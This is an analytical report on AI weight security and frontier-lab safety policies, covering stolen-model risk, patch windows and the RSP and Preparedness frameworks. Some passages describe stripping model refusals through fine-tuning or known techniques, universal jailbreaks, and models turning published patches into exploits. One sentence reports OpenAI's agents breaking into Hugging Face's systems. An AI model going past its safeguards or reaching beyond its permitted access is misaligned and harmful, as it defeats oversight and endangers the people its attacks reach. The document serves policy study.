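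Spending more on running a model has a similar effect. Lyptus measured hacking ability by time horizon, which is how long human experts need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. If computing gets cheaper, a thief with a fixed budget can buy more tokens each year and so reach longer time horizons without changing the weights.

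Further training can add abilities that nobody saw in the first version. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that "scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3". Post-training teaches a model that has already learned from a huge body of text to carry out tasks well. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which was released two months earlier. Kumari reports that on Anthropic's internal test of attacks that seize control of a running program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 tasks and GLM-5.2 on none. Somebody who had stolen that base model in June could in principle have trained it further and reached the August result.

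Few thieves could have done this further training. Z.ai knows its own model and has the chips and training tasks to improve it. A criminal gang usually lacks the chips and the tasks, but a rival state's laboratory might have both, so further training matters more for thieves in RAND's top two classes than for those in the lower ones. Removing a model's refusals is much easier. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals with a known technique, and the model still did most of its normal tasks.

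Legitimate users see the same growth. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits its success in finding browser flaws to improvements over a few months in both the models and its methods for steering them, running many at once and filtering out false alarms. Mozilla doesn't say how much each contributed, so the case is evidence that technique matters but doesn't show how much.

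### How patching lowers the danger

Every security flaw that defenders fix is one less for a thief to exploit with an old model, and defenders now have strong models too. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and that Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity. The fixes went out to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla later got access to Mythos Preview, and CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. A stolen copy of Opus 4.6 would find less to attack in Firefox in May than in January.

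Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to 13 large American firms, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, through Project Glasswing. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a study that compared them with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The 13 disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than the comparison would predict. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the gain was about 40 per cent. The smaller figure is safer to use, partly because Anthropic chose the 13 itself. The study counted disclosed flaws, some of which may still be exploitable.

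Models make the time between a fix's publication and its installation more dangerous, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. When Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to Mythos Preview, the model turned 8 of them into working attacks on its own. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, each giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. By October an open-weight model could do something similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report in which GLM-5.3 made one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. So patching eventually lowers a model's misuse potential, but it can raise that potential for a few days or weeks.

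Hardening a target protects it more against old models than against new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the network that the Astra models always solved. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that this network was easier than a real one because it had no human defenders, one of the main Windows protections was switched off, and a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Irregular's evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

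If an organisation hardens its network enough to trouble Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol probably can't break into it. Defences built against each new generation of models could therefore reduce an older model's misuse potential faster than better elicitation raises it, even while the overall danger from AI hacking grows. How quickly that potential falls depends on ordinary organisations, whose networks are rarely as strong as AISI's. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

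### A laboratory trial in biology

Vaccines, screening of DNA orders and disease surveillance all reduce the harm a pathogen could do, but they can't be rolled out automatically and take longer to put in place than a browser patch. The evidence on how much models help attackers is also much thinner for biology than for hacking.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of 153 novices, run in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. One group could use large language models, and the other had only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

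Only about four people with language models (5.2 per cent) and five with the internet alone (6.6 per cent) finished the sequence. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, but even that was not statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a small hindrance) to 2.62 times (a large help).

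This is some evidence that the models in the trial gave novices little marginal uplift when they were new. It is better evidence than a written test, because the participants had to do the work with their hands. It is weaker evidence about an ageing model, because the trial measured one group of users in one summer. A thief who took a mid-2025 model today could run it with later software, spend far more on each answer and perhaps train it further, none of which the participants could do. The trial also leaves out people with some training, such as the biology graduate whom Heron coaches.

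It is even weaker evidence about models from 2026, which score higher on most tests. A weak result for an older model doesn't show that a newer one would also do poorly, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

### Using the lag to adapt

If every dangerous ability spreads within months or years, one response is to use that time to prepare. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why there is a delay. The cost of training a model to a given level falls over time, as chips get cheaper and training methods improve. More people can therefore afford that level each year (the access effect), and the richest developers can get further with the same money (the performance effect).

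Suppose some level of performance costs $100 million to reach this year and the cost halves every year. In two years, a developer with $25 million can reach it, and a developer with $100 million can train a model that would have cost $400 million this year. The first change is the access effect, which raises what a thief can already get (*A*), and the second is the performance effect, which raises the level of the best rival (*R*). The biggest spenders therefore tend to encounter dangerous new abilities first, and Pilz and colleagues want them to test for these abilities, share what they learn and help governments build defences before the abilities become common.

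Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that trying to permanently stop an ability from spreading requires ever harsher controls, because the number of people who can build it keeps growing. She thinks governments should accept that the ability will spread and use the buffer to make society harder to harm. AISI similarly describes its 4 to 7 months as time for defenders who already have access to the best closed systems to prepare.

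Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, apply the idea to hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a smaller attempt by Z.ai, which delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. The Firefox figures are the best sign that a buffer can be effective.

Critics doubt that most of society can move as fast as Mozilla. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk at the non-profit SaferAI, says that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, replies that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into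 its systems. Both can be right, because a company with engineers on call can use a new open-weight model the week it appears, while a hospital may depend on equipment whose manufacturer no longer issues fixes.

jyn's complaint is that models have made flaws easy to find and fix, and that getting the fixes installed is now the hard part. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes an October in which critical flaws came to light so fast that people started calling it "Black October". He reads the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, and expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. The NCSC, for its part, expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027 and tells organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A hospital that reviews its security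 every two years would miss a six-month buffer altogether.

The length of the buffer is also uncertain, because it ends when one developer decides to publish. AISI has measured the lag for hacking, but nobody has measured it for biology, so a government planning a vaccine programme around a six-month lag would be relying on a figure from another field. If the weights were stolen, defenders who expected half a year to patch their systems would face the new ability from the thief at once, probably without knowing that anybody had it. The adaptation argument therefore depends on keeping new weights secure through the lag, and on keeping older weights secure if they have any ability that open-weight models have been slow to match.

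## Anthropic's security standard for Claude Opus 4 and later models

Anthropic built its security tiers largely around the danger that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary set of rules that ties a model's protection to what the model can do. These rules are fixed, though Anthropic has revised them several times since 2023. It has applied its stricter tier since May 2025.

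### How the threshold triggers the tier

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4. It pairs capability thresholds with sets of protections called AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. Every model starts under ASL-2, whose security measures should "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers".

The relevant threshold for Opus 4 is CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. The model then needs the ASL-3 standard, which combines deployment measures, mainly filters that stop customers from getting dangerous answers, with security measures that protect the weights from theft.

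To judge how much a model helps an attacker, Anthropic compares what the attacker could do with full access to the model and what they could do with the online resources of 2023. The hypothetical attacker has funding and up to a year, but starts with no expertise. Anthropic admits that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

Marginal uplift normally falls as open-weight models improve, but Anthropic in effect measures it against what a thief could have got without the model in 2023. Suppose the resources of 2023 would score 60 on the test that Heron, the invented model, took. Heron's uplift over 2023 is 40 points at release and 52 two years later, because better elicitation has raised its score from 100 to 112. In the hacking example, its uplift over what a thief could really get had reached zero in the eleventh month. Because the 2023 baseline is fixed, the release of better models,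 open or closed, can't bring a model back under the threshold. A developer therefore can't use what others have published to justify weaker security, but it may also have to guard weights that nobody would gain anything by stealing.

Anthropic also allowed for the possibility that thieves would improve a stolen model. Its testers had to assume that theft was possible, work with versions of the model that had no safety training, and try the tools and further training that a realistic attacker would have the resources to use. They left some margin in case the model was stolen "in the months following testing". Six months of accumulated progress in elicitation was enough to prompt a new assessment of existing models as well as new ones, so an older model's tier could rise.

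### Why Opus 4 got ASL-3 without proof

Anthropic had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous leading model, to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2. But the model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected a successor to come near the threshold soon. It decided to put its next most advanced model under ASL-3 whether or not the tests showed a need. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company did this to have the protections ready before they were required and to start finding their faults.

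Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic acknowledged that this evidence did not prove Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

However, the policy lets a model stay under ASL-2 only if Anthropic can show that it is sufficiently far below the threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic has to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which raises the tier. Claude Sonnet 4, which came out alongside Opus 4, had improved less and did not approach the threshold, so it stayed under ASL-2.

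### Which attackers ASL-3 should stop

The security half of ASL-3 should leave Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Version 2.2 sorts the attackers as follows:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist groups and corporate spies | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws |
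| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
| Employees without access to the systems that process weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and insiders working for a state |

Anthropic's standard leaves out the strongest outside attackers because the company expects testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons scientists does gain less from a model that coaches graduates. But this reasoning applies only to the state's own use of the weights. If the state lost them or passed them to a terrorist group, people whom ASL-3 is supposed to keep out would have them.

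It also does not account for strategic value. According to AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that tracks AI companies' safety practices, this will matter most for models that greatly speed up AI research. If rivals can steal such a model immediately, its developer can't put safety first without falling behind. The newsletter advocates working towards SL5, RAND's highest security level, well before companies need it.

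Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls for ASL-3. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so stealing such large files takes longer. Another requires employees who need the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get temporary approval from a second person. Others restrict what software can run on staff laptops and require extra review of changes to sensitive code. About 5.2 per cent of employees worked in security or related jobs, near the low end of the 5 to 10 per cent Anthropic had expected the standard to require.

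Most of these controls protect the whole company. As long as at least one model needs ASL-3, Anthropic has to pay for managed laptops and security staff, so moving one old model to a lower tier would save little unless it were kept on separate systems.

### Asking less of the tier

A company can reduce the protection around a model by moving it to a lower tier or by weakening the requirements of its current tier. Anthropic has weakened the requirements.

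Before 14 May 2025, the only insiders that ASL-3 did not have to protect against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. Version 2.2 of the policy also excluded employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote. RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand an insider with sensitive access, so ASL-3 now covers less than SL3 on this point.

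Anthropic argues that the danger behind CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thinks they are more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the filters, than through theft. On this view, the few employees who could steal the weights hardly change the risk. But a single thief could give the model to a large number of people by posting the weights online.

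AI Lab Watch calls the exception dubious for another reason. It probably covers many employees, and outsiders can often hack an employee's account, so a company that is vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. The newsletter presumes that Anthropic added the exception at the last minute because it had to meet the standard and couldn't meet the old version. The timing fits, but this is a guess about motive, and Anthropic's stated reason could be sincere. The two-person approval rule still applies to the exempted employees, but Anthropic no longer has to show that it could stop them from stealing the weights.

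Version 2.2 also allowed Anthropic to lower the requirements outright if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without comparable safeguards, because Anthropic's share of the added risk would then be small. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The clause makes an otherwise fixed rule depend partly on rivals, but only on their poor safeguards, so a better model elsewhere would not trigger it if that model was well guarded.

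### Moving a model back down

Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that it was still working out whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and that it "may resume operating under ASL-2 protections" if those proved sufficient. It "may also turn off" ASL-3 measures for any model that it determines "not to cross the ASL-3 capabilities threshold".

These sentences allow Anthropic to lower the tier but don't commit it to doing so. The only reason they give for a downgrade is that the model was never dangerous enough for ASL-3, so a downgrade would correct an overcautious first judgement. Anthropic doesn't offer to lower the tier because better models have appeared, an open-weight model has caught up or defences have improved.

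Anthropic also did not set out a separate procedure. The evidence would presumably be the same as for keeping a new model under ASL-2. Anthropic would have to map the likely ways of causing harm, show by testing that the model lacks the skills they require, show that determined researchers can't draw those skills out, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. For a new model, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether it can stay under ASL-2. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy.

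There is no sign that Anthropic has moved Opus 4 or any other model to a lower security standard. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it had been improving the ASL-3 safeguards since activating them. It also described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, because its models now pass most of the quick tests. It therefore can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with people might settle the matter, but stronger models are out before the trials finish.

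A precaution adopted under these conditions tends to become permanent, because the doubt that led to the higher tier also prevents anyone from lowering it. Slow trials should be less of a problem for an old model, though. A result that arrives a year late is useless for deciding whether to release Opus 4, but it could still help decide how to store the model's weights, which haven't changed, provided the trial used up-to-date tools.

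### What survives in version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the policy completely in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons: the ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone, such as SL5. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

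Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for protections it already has. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, no longer defines future levels by lists of controls, which the company came to think too rigid. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected ASL-4 to protect weights against states, but it has dropped such lists, so ASL-4 will not become a defined standard. AI Lab Watch had doubted the promise of protection against states, partly because the details were missing.

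Two thresholds now cover chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's shorthand for them is CB-1 and CB-2.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Stand in for the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon from start to finish |
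| Anthropic's own plan | Maintain or improve on the ASL-3 protections | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses |
| Its recommendation on theft for the whole industry | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights | Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |

CB-1 continues CBRN-3 without the radiological and nuclear parts. For CB-2, Anthropic envisions a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes, and weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The specialists the model would replace might number in the hundreds worldwide. Anthropic again uses a fixed baseline, asking whom the team would have to recruit if it had only the best AI models of 2023.

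CB-2 adds little to Anthropic's own obligations to protect weights from theft. The company thinks a model with this ability probably calls for SL4 across the industry, but it commits on its own only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic left this gap openly and deliberately, so a model can be classed as more dangerous under CB-2 without its weights moving to a higher security tier.

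Anthropic has also changed its promise behind CB-1. Version 2.2 named the attackers whom ASL-3 had to stop. The current text doesn't name them, and Anthropic instead promises to keep its measures equally or more robust over time. If "robust" is measured against the attackers of the day, little has changed. But if it describes only the controls themselves, Anthropic could keep them as strong as they were in 2025 even as they stopped fewer thieves each year.

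The thresholds can also change, as CB-2 did when version 3.3 reworded it in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification. On its face, the new test of replacing a world-leading specialist is harder to meet than helping a team that already has experts. A harder threshold applies to every model, old and new, without any retesting.

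### The pledge to pause

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to act if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company couldn't provide. It could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security measures were in place. The only general exception was the clause about careless competitors.

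Version 3.0 makes the pledge depend on competitors from the start. It applies to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that accompany a dramatic speed-up in AI progress. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It promises nothing in other circumstances, though version 3.1 adds that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

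thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who says that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. That is a fair reading of the text. Anthropic's reply is that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this has not yet happened.

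Anthropic did slow down in late 2026 without being required to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November chief executive Dario Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The company also delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which would give Anthropic time to improve the protection of its weights, among other things. He also said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, which suggests that Anthropic will rarely have the clear lead that would make a pause obligatory.

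According to Mathur, Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive frontier models. If older models stay outside these clusters, the newest weights will be better protected than the older ones, even though Anthropic will not have lowered the older models' protection.

### Weights that Anthropic has promised to keep

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that its staff use extensively but never release. Its reasons included the value of old models to researchers and to users attached to them, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

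Anthropic has therefore given up deleting its released models, the one sure way to end the duty to guard them. For a few months this promise conflicted with version 2.2, which made deletion the last resort when security failed. Version 3.4 has no deletion clause, which ends the conflict but also removes the last resort.

Between May 2025 and the middle of 2026, Anthropic released at least four versions of Opus (4, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.8). If it released four a year and kept them all, it would have forty after ten years. Storing them would be cheap. At two terabytes per model, with three copies of each, they would take up 240 terabytes, or about a dozen large hard drives.

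The hard part is guarding all forty models equally well. A thief who wants help with a pathogen needs only the easiest one to steal that can provide it. If one such model is protected only to ASL-2, the stronger protection around the other thirty-nine won't stop him. Old weights add little risk while they are as hard to steal as the newest model's, but a lot once they are easier to steal.

Retirement can make strong protection easier, however. Much of the burden of the higher tiers comes from people needing to use the weights, and a retired model could sit encrypted on an isolated network that almost nobody touches. When Anthropic stops serving a model, it could therefore raise the model's protection to a level that would be hard to sustain in daily use. Preservation does add some risk, because a reliable archive needs several copies in different places and each copy is another target. The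 weights would also return to more exposed machines if researchers or customers wanted the model back.

The current policy barely addresses such an archive. Version 2.2 set conditions under which Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model. Anthropic now has to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover publicly available models and some that the company uses internally. They don't cover a retired model unless Anthropic chooses to include it.

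This matters most for models that never reached ASL-3. Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2 because of tests in 2025, and better elicitation could one day bring it over the threshold. Under version 2.2, six months of progress in elicitation could have prompted a new assessment. Version 3.4 doesn't require anyone to retest a retired model, even though Anthropic has promised to keep the model's weights for the life of the company.

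## Company policies that compare a model with its rivals

Anthropic's thresholds compare a model with the tools people had in 2023, so other companies' later models hardly affect its security tier. Other developers do consider rival models, for example when deciding which of their own models need thorough testing, or how much protection to require once another developer has been careless. A comparison with rivals can also be a reason to publish a model's weights, which ends their protection.

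### A threshold for developers who are behind

Fully testing whether a model can help with biological weapons can require outside experts, further training of the model and trials with volunteers. A developer whose models are far behind the leading ones may doubt that it needs such a test. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has drafted a template policy for such companies, with blanks for each to fill in. The template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, relies on tests that need few resources until a model gets close to having dangerous abilities.

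The developer can treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk as long as it meets three conditions. Its general abilities must be below the General Capability Threshold, which METR sets a little under the best models of early 2024. It must score well below those models and human experts on a few tests of worrying skills, such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The developer must also not have trained it specially on chemical or biological data.

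The General Capability Threshold is a list of scores on public tests, including MATH (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). A model crosses the threshold if it reaches any one of these scores. METR leaves the scores for companies to fill in but gives reference scores, including GPT-4o's 76.6 per cent on MATH and 91.0 per cent on HumanEval. If a company chose 70 per cent for MATH and 85 per cent for HumanEval, a model that scored 60 per cent on MATH and 87 per cent on HumanEval would cross the threshold.

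This comparison uses general ability as a stand-in for dangerous ability. If the leading models of early 2024 couldn't help much with a catastrophe, a model that trails them at everything probably can't either. Special training on biological data would undermine that inference, which is presumably why METR has a separate condition for it.

The threshold works like a fixed rule even though it comes from a comparison with other models, because those models are from early 2024 and newer ones don't raise it. But METR offers that date only as an example, and a company can change the scores with a committee's approval and two weeks' delay. A company could therefore make the threshold relative by moving the date forward every year. If it always used the frontier of two years earlier, it could build a model slightly weaker than Heron today and call it pre-frontier, even though Heron can coach somebody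 through making a pathogen. Only the tests of worrying skills could then rule out that label, and only if the company had left those scores alone.

If a model fails any of the three conditions, the company must follow what METR calls Frontier Measures. It notifies its chief executive, staff and an outside auditor, then must look for strong evidence that the model lacks the dangerous abilities. Its testers must try as hard to draw out those abilities as a thief with the full weights might, including by training the model further. They repeat the tests at least every six months because methods for drawing out abilities keep improving.

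Crossing the General Capability Threshold does not by itself require stronger protection of the weights. That duty begins when the tests find a dangerous ability or cannot rule one out, and its strength depends on the ability:

| Ability | Protection for the weights in METR's template |
|---|---|
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | Should stop most cybercrime groups and insiders (roughly RAND's SL3) |
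| Advanced hacking | The company studies whether the harm would outweigh the benefit to defenders, and considers stronger security if so |
| Automated AI research | Should stop leading state hackers, including their top-priority operations (roughly SL5) |

If the company can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities, it has to halt frontier development until it can. METR doesn't describe a way to return to the cheaper measures. It also warns that the Frontier Measures may be inadequate for companies building the most advanced models, since the template mainly covers the stage before that.

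### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help with making known weapons than the tools available in 2021 did. That baseline works like Anthropic's but is two years older.

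OpenAI's policy covers rivals under the heading "Marginal risk". If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to its own, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires in the same area. It must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to back up that claim.

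OpenAI reasons that a rival's careless release raises the danger for everybody and limits how much OpenAI's own precautions can achieve. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared. Anthropic had a similar clause until February 2026.

The clause wouldn't help Heron's developer today, because a stronger rival alone doesn't trigger it and Heron's four stronger rivals are all well guarded. It would apply if somebody published an open-weight model that crossed the same threshold. It could also apply if a rival built a model that crossed the threshold and guarded it badly, even though most thieves would be no better off. In that case, the condition about overall risk ought to stop OpenAI from lowering any safeguards.

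That condition also needs to account for how broad the thresholds are. Suppose High begins at a score of 80 on the pathogen test, a rival publishes a model that scores 85, and OpenAI's model scores 105. Both are High, but a thief who can download the rival's model would still gain 20 points by stealing OpenAI's. To lower its model's protection safely, OpenAI would have to compare how well the two models perform the dangerous task, not just check that both are High.

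OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the clause covers protection against theft. In its passage on Critical models, it uses "safeguards" to cover both "safety and security controls", which would include protection of the weights. But elsewhere, such as in the table that matches protections to thresholds, it lists security controls separately from safeguards. OpenAI could relax its filters on either reading, but it could relax its protection of the weights only if "safeguards" includes security controls.

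The broad reading would give little assurance. If the rival has published its weights, any security is stronger than the rival's, so the promise to exceed the rival's security sets almost no minimum. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether OpenAI was keeping the promise. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High security controls "fine directions" but says it is impossible to judge a level of security from such principles. The controls include strict limits on access, staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits, but OpenAI doesn't name the class of attacker they should stop.

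OpenAI also compares its models with rivals' models, less conspicuously, in its ordinary approval process. When its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from similar models that other companies have released. None of the clause's conditions applies to this step, so the panel could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without OpenAI having to announce it, although nothing shows that this has happened.

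OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the clause either, although it may have had grounds to. By October 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn newly published Firefox fixes into working attacks, which is at least close to OpenAI's High threshold for hacking. OpenAI had tightened its security in August, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger protection and encryption for model weights because the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. It based these steps on what Astra could do and made no comparison with rivals.

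The clause may not last. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for its new practice of documenting the evidence that a training run is safe. By November, it was pausing training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its own standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

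OpenAI has since proposed dealing with careless rivals differently, by holding all developers to common standards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a post in which chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for each company to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing the next capability threshold, so that careful companies don't lose out to careless ones. If governments or companies adopted such standards, OpenAI would have less reason to lower its own protection, but without them the 2025 clause still allows it to.

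### Google DeepMind and Meta

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which measures the added harm from weapons against a "baseline without generative AI". This baseline has the same effect as Anthropic's.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some precautions do little good unless everybody takes them. The protocols included recommended security levels for weights, so the reservation covered those too. It was looser than OpenAI's clause because it didn't require Google to confirm that a particular rival had fallen short or to announce that Google was doing less.

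Under the current version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, Meta chooses a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', and tests them alongside each new model. It uses these models to anticipate risks and publishes the test results for context. The framework has no clause that lowers safeguards because of a rival's release.

| Company | What it compares weapons help with | When rivals may lower its protection | Does that include weight security? |
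|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Tools available in 2021 | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI meets its three conditions | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A world without generative AI | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols (February version) | Yes |
| Meta, April 2026 | Existing tools, without general-purpose AI | No such clause | – |

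Meta bases the security of a model's weights on the model's risk before safeguards. At its High level, the company adds tighter controls on access to the weights and protections against theft. At its Critical level it does the same, but only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The High level has no such qualification, so the written commitment is weaker for the more dangerous model. Competition could still affect security at the Critical level, because a company under pressure from rivals may find fewer precautions commercially practicable.

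Meta's earlier policy depended more on what rival models could do. Until April 2026, its main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once somebody publishes a model as good as Heron at pathogen coaching, Heron no longer meets that test, however dangerous it is. Meta's main test is now whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, meaning that it could be a material factor. Heron could meet this test even if a substitute were free to download. Uniquely enabling a catastrophe is still one of two ways for a model to be classed as Critical.

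Meta changed its definition of frontier AI in the same direction. The definition used to cover models "that exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a new model that only matched a dangerous leading model would have fallen outside it. It now also covers any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and any model likely to be at least as advanced as one that Meta has already judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Meta's past judgements therefore set a minimum that doesn't rise as the frontier advances.

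But the definition covers only models that Meta is developing for deployment, and the company doesn't describe what happens to the weights of a model it has retired. It also says it may drop a catastrophe from its list if the danger no longer meets its criteria. One criterion is that nobody could cause the catastrophe with existing tools other than AI. If ordinary laboratory equipment made a weapon easy to build, Meta could in principle drop that catastrophe for every model at once.

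### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone could then remove the models' refusals or train them for harmful work. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to do this to the larger model before the release.

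The researchers imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had skilled staff, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the model further with OpenAI's reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for successful answers. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without making it noticeably less capable.

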